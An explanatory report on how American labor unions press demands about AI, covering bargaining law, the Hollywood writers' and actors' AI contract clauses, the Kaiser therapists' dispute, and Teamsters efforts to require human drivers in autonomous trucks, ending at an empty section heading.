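# Labor unions' AI demands and limits on frontier AI development

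## How unions make demands, and three kinds of limit on AI

Labor unions negotiate with employers over pay and working conditions and lobby governments on behalf of the workers who belong to them. American unions have done both over artificial intelligence (AI). Unions of hotel workers, screenwriters, actors and hospital staff have signed contracts on how employers may use AI, and other unions have asked legislators for rules. Most of these demands concern AI in a particular workplace or on a public road. But on 1 December 2026, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks, until independently verified safeguards exist. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which a few companies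 build.

Whether unions could help bring about such a pause depends partly on whom they represent, what a contract can bind, when members may lawfully stop work, and who in the labor movement can make commitments on behalf of others.

### Unions, contracts and strikes

Most private-sector bargaining in the United States takes place under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which is enforced by a federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). Bargaining starts with a unit, which the NLRB's *Basic Guide to the National Labor Relations Act* (1997) defines as two or more employees who share a "community of interest" and can reasonably bargain as a group, such as the nurses at one hospital. If at least 30 percent of the employees in the unit want an election, the NLRB can hold one by secret ballot. A union that wins a majority of the votes cast becomes the exclusive representative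 of everyone in the unit, including nonmembers, and the employer may no longer make separate deals with individuals. Supervisors, managers and independent contractors cannot belong to a unit, which could exclude a fair number of senior people at a technology company.

The employer and union must then bargain in good faith over wages, hours and other terms of employment, and put whatever they agree into a written contract. Neither has to agree to anything, so an employer that meets the union, listens, argues and refuses has probably done its duty. The duty covers only certain topics, called mandatory subjects. Either side may decline to discuss the rest, which are called permissive subjects.

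The prospect of a strike, a collective refusal to work, is what tends to move a reluctant employer. How much strikers risk depends on why they strike. An employer cannot fire people who strike for better pay or conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements and call the strikers back only as jobs open up. People who strike over an employer's violation of the National Labor Relations Act get their jobs back even if the employer has to dismiss their replacements. An employer may fire anyone who strikes for an unlawful purpose, such as, in the NLRB's example, forcing one company to stop doing business with another.

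Contracts commonly include a no-strike clause, a promise not to walk out while the contract lasts. An employer can fire workers who break it, except for some protests against unlawful employer conduct and walkouts over abnormally dangerous conditions, such as broken ventilation in a spray-painting shop. So if a hospital brings in a new AI tool in the second year of a three-year contract, the nurses have usually given up the right to strike, their strongest form of pressure, until the contract expires.

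Workers without a union can also strike. The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* describes a 1962 case in which the Supreme Court decided that an employer could not fire non-union workers who had walked out because their shop was too cold. That could matter at AI companies, which probably have few union members.

Government employees fall outside the Act, and many U.S. states forbid them to strike at any time, according to Labor Notes' *No-Strike Clauses*, a guide for union negotiators. In France, the right to strike is constitutional and a union cannot bargain it away, so a union could in principle strike over a new AI system in mid-contract. Workers in Canada may strike only before a contract takes effect or after it expires.

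### Who belongs, and who can commit whom

In 2025, 14.7 million US wage and salary workers, or 10.0 percent, belonged to a union, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). The rate was 20.1 percent in 1983, the first year with comparable data. The public and private sectors have almost equal numbers of union members, 7.3 million and 7.4 million, but the private workforce is more than five times as large, so its membership rate is much lower.

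| US workers, 2025 | Union members |
|---|---|
| All wage and salary workers | 10.0% |
| Public sector | 32.9% |
| Private sector | 5.9% |
| Education, training and library jobs | 32.5% |
| Construction and extraction jobs | 16.4% |
| Transportation and material-moving jobs | 12.8% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 12.0% |
| Computer and mathematical jobs | 3.7% |

These are survey estimates, and a government shutdown prevented the October 2025 survey, so small changes from the year before mean little. Such limitations can't explain the gap between teachers and programmers, which is far too wide. The 3.7 percent figure covers everyone from hospital IT support to actuaries, so it doesn't describe the staff of AI companies in particular.

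Most members belong to a local union, which covers one workplace or area, and through it to a national union (often called an "international" because it has Canadian members). Unions divide power between the two levels differently. The Teamsters have 1.3 million members and hundreds of locals, which negotiate most of the contracts and keep most of the dues. Their headquarters coordinates national negotiations, organizing and political work. At UE, a smaller union that began among electrical workers, the national officers cannot force a local to strike, end a strike or accept a contract. Both unions advertise this local control as unusual, which suggests that headquarters often has more say in other unions.

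National unions can belong to a federation, an alliance that lobbies and campaigns but seldom bargains. The largest, the AFL-CIO, has its own program on AI. The AFL-CIO's *2025 Year-End Report* (2025) puts its membership at nearly 15 million, about as many union members as the government's survey found in the whole country. Since some unions are outside the federation, the AFL-CIO must be counting people whom the survey leaves out, perhaps retirees. The federation has little power over its members. An article of its constitution, reprinted in the AFL-CIO's *Proposed Resolutions and Constitutional Amendments* (2017), describes its affiliates, the national unions that belong to it, as "not subordinate to" the federation. Its officers can publish a policy on AI, but they cannot order an affiliate to strike for it or even to repeat it.

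### How companies build a frontier model

To build a frontier model, a company needs research staff to write the training software, choose the data and test ideas on smaller models. It also needs a very large number of specialized chips, and data centers to house, power and cool them. During the training run, which can last for months, the chips process an enormous amount of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. In further training, the model practices tasks and the software rewards good results. Many copies of the finished model can then run inside products that other companies sell.

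Only a few companies develop frontier AI. The leading American ones include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and companies in China also train strong models. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports on a July 2026 letter signed by staff at those four American companies, who wanted the US government to have tools for slowing AI down if needed. Their method was a petition, which does not require a union or formally put anyone's job at risk.

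Frontier AI development depends on separate groups of workers. Electricians and pipefitters build the data centers, factory workers make the chips, and researchers run the training. A union that represents one group has no automatic claim on the others' work.

### Three kinds of limit, and one example

People who ask for "limits on AI" may mean any of three kinds of limit. A workplace-use limit governs how an employer may use AI on its own workers or in place of them. A deployment limit governs whether an AI system may operate in a market or public place at all, such as whether a driverless truck may use a highway. A development limit governs whether, or how fast, a company may build a more capable model. Examples include a pause, a cap on the computing power used in a training run, and a requirement for government approval before training starts.

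Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health system with more than 240,000 employees, already uses AI to take notes and write summaries in mental health care, the broadcaster KQED reported in *Kaiser Therapists Battle to Fend Off Artificial Intelligence*. Its therapists in Northern California, members of the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), asked for contract language under which new AI tools could assist them but not replace them. Kaiser refused, KQED found. That clause would be a workplace-use limit. It would bind only Kaiser, for the therapists in that unit, for as long as the contract ran, so other clinics could still use the same software as they liked.

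An example of a deployment limit would be a state law barring companies from selling note-drafting software to clinics until the software passed an accuracy test. Every clinic in the state would have to comply, whether or not it had a union. The seller could keep improving the product and sell it in neighboring Nevada.

A development limit would apply to the company that trained the general-purpose model on which the note-drafter runs. If Congress required approval before the next large training run, every clinic that uses the note-drafter could keep using it, because its model already exists. The therapists' jobs would be no safer at first. They might be safer in three years if the approval never came and no more capable system arrived to do more of the therapists' work, but this is an indirect way to protect jobs. A development limit is therefore a poor substitute for a workplace-use limit.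 The reverse is also true, because every hospital in the country could sign the therapists' clause without delaying a single training run.

A call for a "pause" can refer to different kinds of limit. The day after Weingarten's call, the CalMatters guest commentary *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026) argued for a moratorium on AI in schools until teachers have training and the state has stronger privacy rules. That is closest to a deployment limit, since it would not restrict what OpenAI could train. Weingarten asked for limits on both development and deployment, and for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve their own capabilities with little human involvement. She also distinguished AI that helps a teacher teach or a nurse care for a patient from the building of ever more autonomous systems.

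### Four ways to press a demand

Unions press their demands by contract, by legislation, by litigation and by public statement. Kaiser has met some version of each.

The contract is the most familiar way for unions to make demands, and two groups of Kaiser workers have had very different success with it. In 2025 the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees, won an agreement on AI that Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) describe in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. It sets up a task force of five union and five management members, which discusses large technology projects and can make recommendations but has no veto. It also gives more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers a part in proposing uses for AI. The two sides argued hardest over timing. The unions wanted a say from the moment somebody defines the problem a tool is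 meant to solve, while managers raised concerns about confidentiality and about how scattered Kaiser's technology decisions are. Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, though Kochan has followed the Kaiser partnership since 1997 and they wrote before there were results to measure.

The therapists wanted a prohibition and have had a harder time. About 2,400 of them struck for a day in March 2026, joined by more than 23,000 Kaiser nurses (Insurance Journal, 2026). Kaiser Permanente (2026) answered that its AI makes no care decisions, and complained that the union had not made a counteroffer to its full proposal after 31 bargaining sessions. The two sides had no deal in early September, according to KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser's use of AI* (2026).

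Legislation can cover non-union employers. *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* (Romeo, 2026) reports that health workers have pursued it alongside bargaining. But a law needs a majority of legislators, who also hear from employers. Unions can also seek political pressure short of a law. For example, a resolution before San Francisco's supervisors opposed three of Kaiser's contract demands, including more freedom to refer patients to AI-based therapy.

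Litigation works only where someone has arguably broken an existing rule. The AFL-CIO and its allies filed or assisted dozens of lawsuits against the Trump administration in 2025. Complaints to regulators work similarly. CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) describes one that NUHW filed with California authorities, alleging that Kaiser violated state law by screening patients with an automated algorithm and no clinician's oversight. Kaiser denies that AI makes clinical decisions, which may not contradict the allegation if the algorithm is a scored questionnaire that Kaiser does not count as AI. Without a law against training a more capable model, a union has little to sue over if it wants to limit AI development.

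A public statement, such as Weingarten's call, is the easiest way for a union to make a demand, but it binds nobody. It can still put the demand on the agenda, or help a politician already inclined to support it do so openly.

One recent deal does not fit neatly into any of these channels. In September 2026 the AFT, its New York City affiliate and Microsoft announced a privacy and safety standard for AI in schools, which AFT (2026) described as legally enforceable and negotiated over months. Microsoft does not employ the teachers, so the deal is not a collective bargaining agreement and looks more like a large customer's terms of purchase. It shows that an AI company will sign an agreement with a union, at least on student data and safety in a market the company wants to enter.

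### What would have to be true

To win a limit on frontier AI development, unions would have to want one, have a lawful way to press for it, stay united enough to keep pressing, and have leverage over the people who decide. Those people are in a few companies, Congress and federal agencies.

A union leader's essay is weak evidence that the union wants limits on frontier AI development. A convention vote would be stronger evidence. Money budgeted for lobbying, or a demand the union kept when it could have traded it for pay, would be stronger still, because these cost the union or its members money. If many unions take up AI but address only their own members' workplaces, that is evidence that unions don't want broader limits.

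The evidence on the law is in statutes and in rulings by the NLRB and the courts. Unions would have a good deal of legal room to press demands about an AI company's training plans if a ruling treated those plans as a condition of its employees' work. They would lose that room if a ruling treated the plans as management's business alone, or treated a strike over them as a secondary boycott, which is pressure on a neutral company to stop doing business with the company the union is in dispute with. Lobbying and speech remain lawful either way, so unfavorable rulings would leave unions with fewer and probably weaker options.

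Unions can easily claim to be united when none of them has to give anything up. Their unity is better tested when members' interests diverge, as they may between teachers who fear AI and construction workers who build its data centers. It would be strong evidence of unity if an affiliate gave up work to support a common position, and strong evidence of division if two affiliates lobbied on opposite sides of a bill. Because the AFL-CIO cannot command its affiliates, a long silence from a large one should also count as some evidence of division.

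Leverage is the hardest to judge, because a company or a legislator may do what a union asks for reasons of their own. Microsoft, for example, may have wanted a privacy standard anyway to reassure school districts. The most convincing case would be one in which a developer or a legislature had settled on a course, a union made that course harder to pursue, and the decision changed. Low union membership among the people who train models would be evidence against leverage, as would signs that a company could easily replace workers who walked out. Pressure on a developer's customer is weaker evidence of leverage over the developer. A strike can force Kaiser to cancel a day of appointments, but the company that trained the model behind Kaiser's software may hardly be affected.

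## Contract limits on employers' use of AI: Hollywood writers and actors

Two Hollywood strikes in 2023 led to some of the most detailed AI clauses in American union contracts. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents film and television writers, and SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors and other performers. Both bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for Disney, Netflix, Amazon and most other big studios and streaming services, so each union's contract covers nearly all the large employers.

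### Why AI became a strike issue

A screenwriter usually earns more for a first draft than for rewriting somebody else's, and the credit on the finished film affects what the writer earns when it is shown again. If software could produce the rough draft, a studio might hire a writer to fix it, pay the lower rate and argue that the story was never the writer's. Dalton (2023) reported in *Writers strike* that stars feared losing control of their likenesses through scans, and that unknown actors feared studios would use scans to replace them altogether. Dalton thought widespread displacement very unlikely during the three-year contracts then under negotiation, but both sides knew that a concession in one contract is hard to reverse in the next.

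On 1 May 2023, just before the strike, the writers' guild listed both sides' positions in a chart (WGA 2023). The guild wanted to ban AI from writing or rewriting scripts, studios from using AI output as source material, and anyone from training AI on scripts written under the contract. The studios rejected all three demands and offered annual meetings to discuss advances in technology. AI took up one row of the long chart, which was mostly about pay and staffing. The guild valued its proposals at about $429 million a year and the studios' offer at about $86 million, so the writers would quite possibly have gone on strike even without the AI dispute.

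Three days later AMPTP (2023) said that AI raised hard creative and legal questions that needed more discussion. It added that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person, so AI could not earn a writing credit. That was a fair point, but it didn't settle what a writer should be paid for rewriting an AI-generated draft.

By August, 113 days into the strike, the studios were promising that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script, according to ABC News' *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* (2023). The guild turned that down too. DLA Piper (2023) reported that the strike lasted 148 days and that writers could return to work on 27 September. In under five months, the studios had gone from offering meetings to accepting a binding article on AI. This is good evidence of leverage over an employer, but because the strike covered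 so many issues, it's unclear how much the writers gave up elsewhere to get the AI clauses.

The actors' strike began on 14 July 2023, after 97.9 percent of voting members had authorized it, according to SAG-AFTRA (2023). SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) presented the studios as wanting to scan background actors, pay them for half a day, and use their likenesses forever without consent. The AMPTP called this a deliberate distortion and said its proposal required performers' consent for digital replicas. The union was a party to the dispute and wrote its version as a mock dialogue between "Us" and "Them," so it is weak evidence of what the studios' draft contained. Both accounts might be partly true if the studios meant to collect a single broad consent at hiring. The union suspended the strike on 9 November, after 118 days.

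### What the writers won

The writers' AI rules are in Article 72 of their contract, reprinted in *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023). They begin by stating that AI is not a person, so it can't be a writer and its output can't be "literary material," the contract's term for the scripts and stories that writers produce. A studio may still generate as much text as it likes, although the union's own summary, "AI can’t write or rewrite literary material" (WGA, 2023), sounds like a ban.

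A studio that gives a writer unpublished AI text to work from must disclose where the text came from. It cannot treat the text as assigned material, which would lower the writer's pay, or as source material, which would reduce the writer's credit. It also cannot use the text to deny the writer separated rights, which are certain rights the creator of an original story keeps, such as the right to publish it as a book. Because the rule covers only unpublished text, a studio could have tried to avoid it by publishing an AI story as an e-book and then hiring a writer to "adapt" it. The studios promised not to publish AI text to evade the rule.

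Writers may use AI if the company consents, and the result counts fully as their literary material. A company can't require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write, but it can require one that checks for plagiarism. The guild can also call each company to a meeting about its use of AI at least twice a year.

Suppose a studio has software write a complete heist screenplay and wants a writer, Ana, to revise it. (Article 72 contains an almost identical example.) The studio may do this and tell Ana to base her work on the draft, but it must tell her that AI wrote it. It owes her at least the minimum for a full screenplay, rather than a rewrite fee, plus the extra sum she would be due if she had started with no assigned material. The AI draft can't reduce her credit.

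If the studio then hires Ben to revise Ana's version, it owes him only the ordinary rewrite minimum, because he is rewriting a person's work. Ana's script counts in deciding his credit. According to the WGA's contract summary (2026), Ben's minimum under the 2026 contract would be $57,500 on a high-budget film if his contract specified a "page-one rewrite." That means he was to replace all or nearly all of her script.

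The AI draft therefore doesn't reduce the minimum fee the studio owes Ana. It may still save time or let an executive try out fifty premises before hiring anyone, and Article 72 doesn't require the studio to pay for that. The article also doesn't expressly forbid a studio from filming the AI draft without a writer. Copyright is probably a stronger deterrent to doing so, since the studios themselves argued in 2023 that nobody can copyright AI material.

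### What the actors won

The actors' 2023 contract relies mainly on consent. SAG-AFTRA (2023) defines an employment-based digital replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness, made with the performer's physical participation, that shows the performer in scenes they did not perform. A producer must normally give 48 hours' notice before making one and get separately signed consent. Time spent being scanned generally counts as work time.

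The producer needs consent again to use the replica in new material, with a "reasonably specific" description of the use. Pay depends on the work the replica replaces. If an actor comes in for one day and the replica performs scenes that would have taken four more, the producer owes four more days' pay, plus residuals (payments for later showings) where they would normally apply. The producer must estimate the extra days in good faith and by objective criteria. To use the replica in a different film, the producer must get new consent and negotiate a separate fee, though performers can agree in advance to a named series of films. Producers also need the performer's consent and must negotiate a fee to use a replica made independently of the film.

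These rules have many exceptions. Producers don't need consent when a scene stays substantially as scripted or when they do ordinary post-production work such as noise reduction. In 2023, dubbing into a foreign language was also exempt. Some highly paid performers get no extra pay for their replicas.

A larger weakness is that consent can be a condition of getting the job. SAG-AFTRA's *FAQs on AI* told members that a producer may refuse to hire someone who declines to be scanned. The union added that producers had done this before, but less openly. A famous actor can probably bargain over the scan, but a background actor who objects may lose the day's work.

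The contract set separate rules for synthetic performers, characters that look like human actors but aren't recognizable as any particular actor and aren't voiced by a person. A studio that wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any," but the union could not veto the use. Union members could take violations to arbitration, in which a neutral outsider decides the dispute, but the arbitrator could only award money, not order the studio to remove the character from the film.

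### The 2026 agreements

Neither union struck over its next contract. Fortune (2026) reported that the writers reached a deal in April 2026 after roughly three weeks of talks. The actors' talks ended on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026), almost two months before their contract expired. Both deals run for four years instead of the usual three. If they contain the usual no-strike promises, neither union could strike over its AI terms again until 2030.

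The writers' change, in the WGA's memorandum of agreement (2026), is short. The actors won more, as the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows.

| Subject | 2023 contracts | 2026 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing scripts to train AI | Writers keep their right to object in law | Studio must also notify the guild of certain paid licenses and meet on request |
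| Licensing performances to train AI | Regular talks about possible pay | Studio must notify the union of certain paid licenses and meet on request |
| Replica made from existing footage, without a scan | Not expressly covered | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Dubbing with a replica | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Independently made replica | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Consent, with a minimum fee and residuals |
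| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and bargaining | Also a test of added value, with potentially higher damages |

The change on synthetic performers was a compromise. People in the industry had expected SAG-AFTRA to demand a "Tilly Tax," named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood, under which a studio using a synthetic performer would have paid into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that the studios considered this unacceptable because they had not yet used synthetic performers and dislike writing rules for hypothetical technology. They agreed instead not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" compared with both a live actor and a digital replica of one. If talks over a particular use fail, the union can seek damages above what a human would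 have earned.

The two sides did not define "significant additional value." Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that the uncertainty deters studios because they can't know how an arbitrator will rule, and that bargaining and arbitration would add about a month to a production schedule. This seems plausible for a cautious studio with a release date to meet, but the deterrent may not last beyond the first ruling if the arbitrator reads the phrase broadly. Members approved the contract with 91.4 percent of the vote, but turnout was only 19.3 percent, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*.

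Health insurance was a key concern for the writers in 2026, and their union had limited bargaining power to divide between health coverage and AI. The WGA projected at least $321 million in additional contributions to its health fund over four years. On AI, it kept its 2023 protections and added the notice rule, a modest gain for a union that had demanded an outright ban on training three years earlier.

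### The video game strike and a test case

Video game performers, whom SAG-AFTRA represents under a different contract, went on strike for 11 months in 2024–25, mainly over AI (The Star, *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike*, 2025). The union suspended the strike on 11 June 2025, and it formally ended in July, when members approved the new contract with 95 percent of the vote. The companies that sign such contracts include Activision and Electronic Arts, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2025).

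The performers won an immediate raise of 15.17 percent and rules on consent and disclosure for AI replicas, Comics Beat (2025) reported. They also won the right to suspend their consent during a strike, so that a company could not keep generating new lines from their replicas. Such protections preserve the union's bargaining power, because a strike works by withholding labor. SAG-AFTRA had told members that under the 2023 film contract, a producer with consent from before a strike could keep using a replica within the limits of that consent. The 2026 film contract bars producers from using a replica during a strike wherever the use requires consent and the performer could lawfully refuse to work.

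A dispute over the game *Fortnite* tested the duty to bargain over AI. In May 2025 SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the NLRB against Llama Productions, a subsidiary of the game's maker, Epic Games. Llama had used AI to voice Darth Vader. James Earl Jones, the character's original voice, had agreed before his death to let Respeecher use his archived recordings (Carcasole, *SAG-AFTRA files unfair labor practice charge over AI Darth Vader in Fortnite*), and the union did not object to that. But other actors had been voicing Vader in games, and the union alleged that Llama changed the terms of employment without notifying it or bargaining (National Law Review, *SAG-AFTRA Strikes Back*, 2025).

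The charge was based on federal labor law, so it did not test the consent clauses in the film and television contract. When SAG-AFTRA explained the 2023 deal to members, it had no arbitration decision to confirm its long-held position that older contract language granting studios a performer's "simulated likeness" was void. Epic continued with AI characters, and in April 2026 it let people who build *Fortnite* games add ones that run on models from Google and the voice company ElevenLabs.

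### A precedent, or a license to use AI?

Tom Davenport, a professor of information technology, told Fortune (2023) that he hoped the writers' deal would be a model for other content businesses. The law firm McGuireWoods (2023) judged that the guild had been "tentatively successful" in obtaining its AI demands. That judgment is generous, because the guild fully won only one of the three demands on the May 2023 chart, the one on source material. It got a weaker version of the ban on AI writing and failed to win the ban on training.

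Others read the same clauses as permission. When the strike ended, Vice pointed out in a headline that studios could still use AI. In *A Pyrrhic Victory*, Grindley argues that the clauses appear to curtail AI but rest on the implicit assumption that studios will use it. At least one writer accepted the terms, describing them to LAist as "us being open to the future," even though every writer he knew loathed AI.

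Ana's case mostly supports the critics on the facts. A studio may do almost anything it wanted with AI, provided it discloses the AI draft and pays the writer in full. But if the studio wanted the AI draft so it could pay writers less, the full-pay rule removes much of the reason to use one. This works only while the studio still wants a human writer. A studio satisfied with the AI draft alone would not hire Ana at all, and studios may come closer to that position as models improve. The actors' newer rules at least cover roles that no human performs.

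Other unions could copy these methods, some of which would work well enough at a hospital or a newspaper. They would have more trouble matching the Hollywood unions' bargaining position, because Hollywood's main employers negotiate together and a strike by writers or actors can stop most of their productions.

### Whether any clause binds an AI developer

These clauses bind the studios and game companies that signed them, which are mostly customers of AI developers. None of the clauses limits what an AI company may build.

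SAG-AFTRA acknowledged this limit in its advice to members. On the picket lines, some had raised the idea of banning AI. The union answered that it had aimed for guardrails, that federal law restricts what it can bargain over, and that it cannot control companies it has no bargaining relationship with. It has since supported laws and declarations on frontier AI, but these are separate from its contracts.

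Amazon is a partial exception, since it owns a studio in the AMPTP and trains its own general-purpose models, but the AI clauses apply only to its film and television work. The 2026 notice rule covers licenses to a "non-affiliated third party," so Amazon's studio apparently would not have to tell the guild if it supplied scripts to Amazon's AI researchers. The rule also leaves out licenses the studio isn't paid for and models that aren't available to the public.

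The dispute over training data affects AI developers most directly, because they use scripts and performances to build models. In 2023 the writers demanded a ban on training AI on scripts. Article 72 instead preserves their right to argue that training on their work violates rights they have kept. SAG-AFTRA also failed to win a ban and told members that none of the Hollywood unions had one. It said it could return to the subject if courts found that training requires consent.

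The unions have since pressed their case outside bargaining. Studios own most of the scripts and footage, so in December 2024 the guild wrote to the heads of seven studios and streaming companies, urging them to stop what it calls AI theft of writers' work. The guild also supports bills that would require developers to disclose the copyrighted works they train on, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026 the guild and SAG-AFTRA joined other entertainment unions in a brief supporting The New York Times in its lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI. An earlier brief supported Thomson Reuters against Ross Intelligence, which had used legal summaries from Reuters' Westlaw service to train a search tool. An appeals court ruled in September 2026 that Ross's copying was not fair use, but it distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts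 Stand on AI Training* (2026). The ruling therefore leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted works is fair use.

If the unions won this demand, a developer would need permission to train on a script and would probably have to pay. That could raise costs a good deal if the same rule applied to books, news and other training material, and a company short of money or data might train more slowly for a while. But copyright protection, however strong, doesn't limit how capable a model is allowed to be. A developer could license scripts, or train on other material if refused, and still build as powerful a system as it liked. If writers received a share of the license fees, some of their income would depend on developers continuing to train models.

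## Rules that keep a person at the controls: trucks and ports

A union contract binds only the employers that sign it, and the companies that develop driverless trucks, such as Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI, are mostly not the companies that employ Teamsters. Because the union can't bargain with these developers over whether a truck needs a driver, it has asked state legislators to limit deployment by requiring a trained person in the cab of any heavy autonomous truck on a public road. Dockworkers want similar protection from automated cranes, but they can bargain with the companies that would use the cranes, and a dock strike can stop much of the country's trade.

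### Two vetoes in California

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has allowed driverless cars since 2018, but its rules that year barred autonomous vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters' first bill, AB 316, therefore covered autonomous trucks that could not yet legally operate in the state. According to 404 Media, legislators had some concern about how the DMV had handled permits in San Francisco, and they presented the bill as a way to act before problems arose.

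AB 316 would have required a "human safety operator" inside any autonomous vehicle of 10,001 pounds or more, as La explained in *Regulate driverless trucks*. The requirement would have lasted at least five years, which made it more like a long trial period than a permanent ban. Manufacturers would have had to report collisions within ten days, and the DMV would have reported to the legislature by 2029 or five years after testing began.

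The legislature passed the bill in September 2023 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom said existing regulation made it unnecessary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* (2023). The bill had passed by margins large enough to override the veto, but California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than forty years.

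Newsom told the state's labor agency to recommend ways to soften any job losses, Carrier Management (2023) reported, but he didn't promise to protect the jobs themselves. Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher, head of the California Labor Federation, called the veto shocking and estimated that removing drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs, according to Insurance Journal's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Have Human Drivers Ride in Autonomous Trucks* (2023).

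The union tried again in 2024 with AB 2286. The California Air Resources Board's summary shows that the bill proposed much the same rule, and Newsom vetoed it too. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that critics said the bill bypassed the regulator, which had just published its own draft rules.

A third, narrower bill, AB 33, would have banned driverless vehicles from delivering commercial goods directly to homes or businesses, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *AB 33* (2025). It passed the Assembly, but a senator had it moved to the inactive file in September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB33*, and it was still there in June 2026.

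The Teamsters have backed human-operator bills in other states, including Massachusetts. A compromise might look like Kentucky's 2024 law, which the legislature passed over the governor's veto. It authorized driverless vehicles but required a safety driver in the heaviest trucks until mid-2026. States have been able to set their own rules because there are no federal ones, as Jenkins (2026) noted in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*.

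### What the April 2026 rules allow

On 28 April 2026 the California DMV lifted its ban on heavy autonomous vehicles. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must now test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver, and then for another 500,000 miles without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. It must also prepare a "safety case," a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

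The mileage requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. Only 100,000 of the miles at each stage have to be driven in California, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). One busy long-haul truck can cover that distance in about a year.

For now, driverless trucks may not haul hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, or do household moves. They also may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as warehouses and fuel stations. The 2024 draft would have confined them to roads with limits of 50 or more, but the DMV loosened the rule considerably before adopting it.

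Under the rules, a company may still use remote drivers, who steer from elsewhere, and remote assistants, who give a truck guidance in situations it can't handle. Remote drivers of heavy trucks need the right license and must obey the usual limits on working hours. But the DMV told the committee that it would accept a foreign license, so these drivers could be working outside the United States. Their location matters little to motorists as long as they are competent and the connection is reliable, but for a truck driver in Fresno, losing a job to someone abroad is about as bad as having it eliminated.

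### The lawsuit

Teamsters California sued in Alameda County Superior Court on 5 August 2026, mainly on procedural grounds. California agencies must complete a detailed economic study, called a standardized regulatory impact assessment, before they adopt a "major" regulation. Teamsters California (2026) puts the threshold at $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year. The DMV estimated the cost of its rules at $5.8 million and skipped the study.

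Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union's own estimate was almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year, or almost $576 million with indirect costs. The difference is largely what companies would spend to enter the California market, on trucks, buildings, technicians and test drivers. This is an odd argument from a union worried about jobs, since part of the sum is wages for new jobs. It may still be a good legal argument, because the threshold depends on the size of a rule's economic effects, not on who gains.

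The union also argues that the DMV failed to consider the danger to other motorists. It wants the court to set the rules aside, bar the DMV from enforcing them and declare them a major regulation.

Press reports differ on how many jobs are at stake. In the complaint, as Riquelmy quotes it, the Teamsters argue that driverless trucks could eventually eliminate the jobs of "more than 200,000 employee semi-truck drivers" in California. Engadget's *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* gives a figure of 400,000, which includes a similar number of self-employed drivers. Neither figure is a forecast, because both count every driver who might one day be replaced, including some who haul cargo that the April rules still reserve for human drivers.

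The DMV, however, said the rules were unlikely to eliminate any California jobs. That may be nearly true for the first year, when every test truck has a safety driver, but it is hard to believe for the next ten years if the trucks work, because much of the reason to buy a driverless truck is to save the cost of a driver.

Popa (2026) reported in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that, despite the suit, the DMV issued the first permits to Aurora and Kodiak within days, and that Kodiak put a handful of trucks on the road, mostly around its Mountain View office. These permits require a safety driver behind the wheel. The suit appears to be still pending.

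Even a complete victory in court might only delay the trucks, since the DMV could do the study and adopt the same rules again. But delay could help the union a lot because California was about to change governors. In March 2026, *California politics could cause a reversal on autonomous trucks* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) described driverless trucks as a litmus test for Democrats who wanted labor's support. That month Xavier Becerra, one of those Democrats, posted that "Trucks still need drivers." Engadget noted that he had taken this position only after unions pressured him. By August, according to Teamsters California, he had committed to reversing the heavy-truck rules if elected.

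Becerra won in November. *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race* (Trageser, 2026) quotes a columnist's prediction that Becerra will prioritize unions' agendas. He probably can't repeal the rules quickly, since California agencies generally have to follow the same public process to repeal a regulation as to adopt one, and the April rules took twenty months from first draft to adoption. Unions so far have only a campaign promise, but if he does reverse the rules, it will be good evidence that unions can change a government's course on AI deployment without a strike.

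### How dangerous are the trucks?

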